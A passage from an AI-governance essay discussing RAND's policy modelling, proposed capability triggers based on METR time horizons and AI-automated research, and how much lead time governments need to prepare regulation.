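RAND has also tested AI policies with an economic model. Sytsma (2025) built it for *Managing AI's Economic Future* and used robust decision making to look across thousands of futures for automation policies that would support growth without making wealth much more unequal. The model distinguishes horizontal automation, in which machines take over people's work, from vertical automation, which improves processes that machines already carry out. A bank automates horizontally when it replaces its clerks with an AI system, and vertically when it replaces that system with a better one.

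RAND's newsletter summarises the main result as an asymmetric policy in which governments would strongly reward vertical automation and moderately restrain horizontal automation. Sytsma concludes that governments can choose such incentives now, without knowing exactly how AI will develop.

Simple arithmetic, separate from Sytsma's model, suggests why this could be robust. If *s* is the share of output that goes to workers, *Y* is output and *N* is the number of workers, the average wage is

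$$w=\frac{sY}{N}$$

If a better machine raises output and leaves workers' share of it unchanged, wages rise. If a machine takes over people's work and cuts their share from 60% to 54%, wages rise only if output grows by more than 60/54 − 1, or about 11%. A government that can't predict how much output will grow therefore knows that wages will rise in the first case, but not whether they will rise in the second. This argument fails if better machines also reduce workers' share, for example because companies give the machines more of the new work. Researchers can use a model to test how often that would matter, but every run relies on the same account of how the economy works.

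Nobody seems to have published a comparable study of catastrophic AI risk, or one that uses a model to apply adaptive pathways to AI. *Rebooting AI Governance* proposes using methods for deep uncertainty in AI governance, partly because it involves both technology and society. The obstacle is the lack of an agreed model of how a testing rule would affect the chance of losing control of an AI system, whereas economists have long experience of modelling wages and output. Exploratory modelling could still help identify which assumptions would change the choice of policy.

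### RAND's triggers and the latest measurements

Sarma and colleagues propose two triggers: AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own, and AI automating more than half of AI research. Both are much easier to observe than AGI, but neither is precise.

One example is a project of 80 working hours, or two weeks. METR's best measurement by May 2026 was a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours. If a model's success rate falls from 50% to 20% when a task becomes five times as long, and rises to 80% when it becomes one-fifth as long, the date of the trigger depends on how often the model has to succeed. This slope is invented, but the curve has the form that METR uses.

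| Success rate required on 80-hour projects | 50% time horizon needed | If the horizon doubles every four months | If it doubles every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 hours | Reached by May 2026 | Reached by May 2026 |
| 50% | 80 hours | Early 2027 | Autumn 2027 |
| 80% | About 400 hours | Late 2027 | Early 2029 |

The trigger's wording, that AI systems "demonstrate the capacity", fits any row. Someone who requires one success could say the trigger has already fired, while someone who wants a dependable system could wait until 2029. OpenAI's estimates for its own research tasks imply a horizon of about three hours in October 2026. From there, AI systems would reach a 50% success rate on 80-hour projects in spring 2028 at the faster rate and summer 2029 at the slower one.

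The closest figure for the second trigger comes from Anthropic, which said in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. This measure differs from the one RAND proposes. It covers a single company, and people still supervised the work Claude led. Anthropic reported the figure itself, using ratings made by its own models.

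Two measurements can't show what happens next. The share would pass half in February 2027 if it kept rising by 25 points every six months, or in October 2026 if it followed an S-shaped curve through the same two points. It could also stall because Claude took over the easiest work first. Staff impressions wouldn't settle the matter, because people can misjudge how much AI helps them. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by METR in which experienced programmers worked 19% slower with that year's AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

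Passing half wouldn't necessarily make progress much faster. If AI does a share *s* of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, one step after another, research speeds up by a factor of at most

$$\frac{1}{1-s}$$

That is 1.35 at 26%, 2 at 50% and 10 at 90%. The report adds that companies may need more automation just to maintain their current pace. The 50% trigger is therefore more useful as an early warning than as a sign that rapid acceleration has begun, and it works as a warning only if the share takes long enough to grow from 50% to 90%.

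### Would a signpost leave time to act?

The report also advises against treating its indicators as trip wires that automatically set off a response. AI systems have already passed professional exams and beaten benchmarks whose designers expected them to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Sarma and colleagues conclude that people can't specify thresholds or the right responses well enough in advance. But the same history also suggests a case for automatic responses, because officials can easily ignore a trigger that only obliges them to reconsider their plans.

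The council that builds its sea wall in stages has to start work before the sea reaches the critical height, and AI policy has the same problem. Suppose a government wants a new regulator in place before AI can complete projects of 167 hours, a working month, half the time. If setting up the regulator takes *t* months and the horizon doubles every *D* months, work has to start when the horizon reaches

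$$\frac{167}{2^{t/D}}$$

hours. If *t* is 24 months, the starting point is 2.6 hours when the horizon doubles every four months and 15.5 hours when it doubles every seven. METR had measured nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025 and at least 16 hours for a later model by May 2026. On these assumptions, a government that had not started by then was already late at either rate.

*Radical Optionality* calls this difficulty the pacing problem, because technology often changes faster than laws can. The International AI Safety Report, a review by a large group of researchers, needed two updates in 2025 because AI was advancing too fast for a yearly schedule. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe exercises about AGI in which some participants wanted an aggressive response that would have required bypassing the US government's usual procedures.

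Governments could save time by preparing the response before the signpost appears. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) recommends monitoring what AI can do and using conditional controls, which apply only in specified circumstances. A legislature might agree now to require outside testing of any model above a certain level, and fund the testers in advance. If that cut the delay from 24 months to three, the government could wait until the horizon reached 99 hours at the faster rate or 124 at the slower one. The government would also need tests that can measure horizons that long, which METR did not have in May 2026.

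This kind of preparation assumes fairly smooth progress. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) warns that a system can change abruptly and that the effects can spread quickly to other systems. A government could miss the signpost if a company went from 50 hours to 300 with one unreleased model. For this reason, the RAND report recommends that companies track how far AI is automating their own research, in a form they could later share with regulators.

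Governments can also wait for different evidence before adopting different policies. Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on what a model can do before its release, because a model that helps someone design a dangerous pathogen is a threat even if nobody sells it. Governments could wait for changes in employment and wages before helping workers, although they would need years to build the programmes.

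The report concedes that some heads of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years, and that if they are right, much of the preparation it recommends would come too late. It treats this as a reason to start immediately. That makes sense for testing and expertise, which are cheap and useful in most futures. But before imposing an expensive restriction, a government that can't wait for the signpost has to judge how likely early AGI is, and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe.
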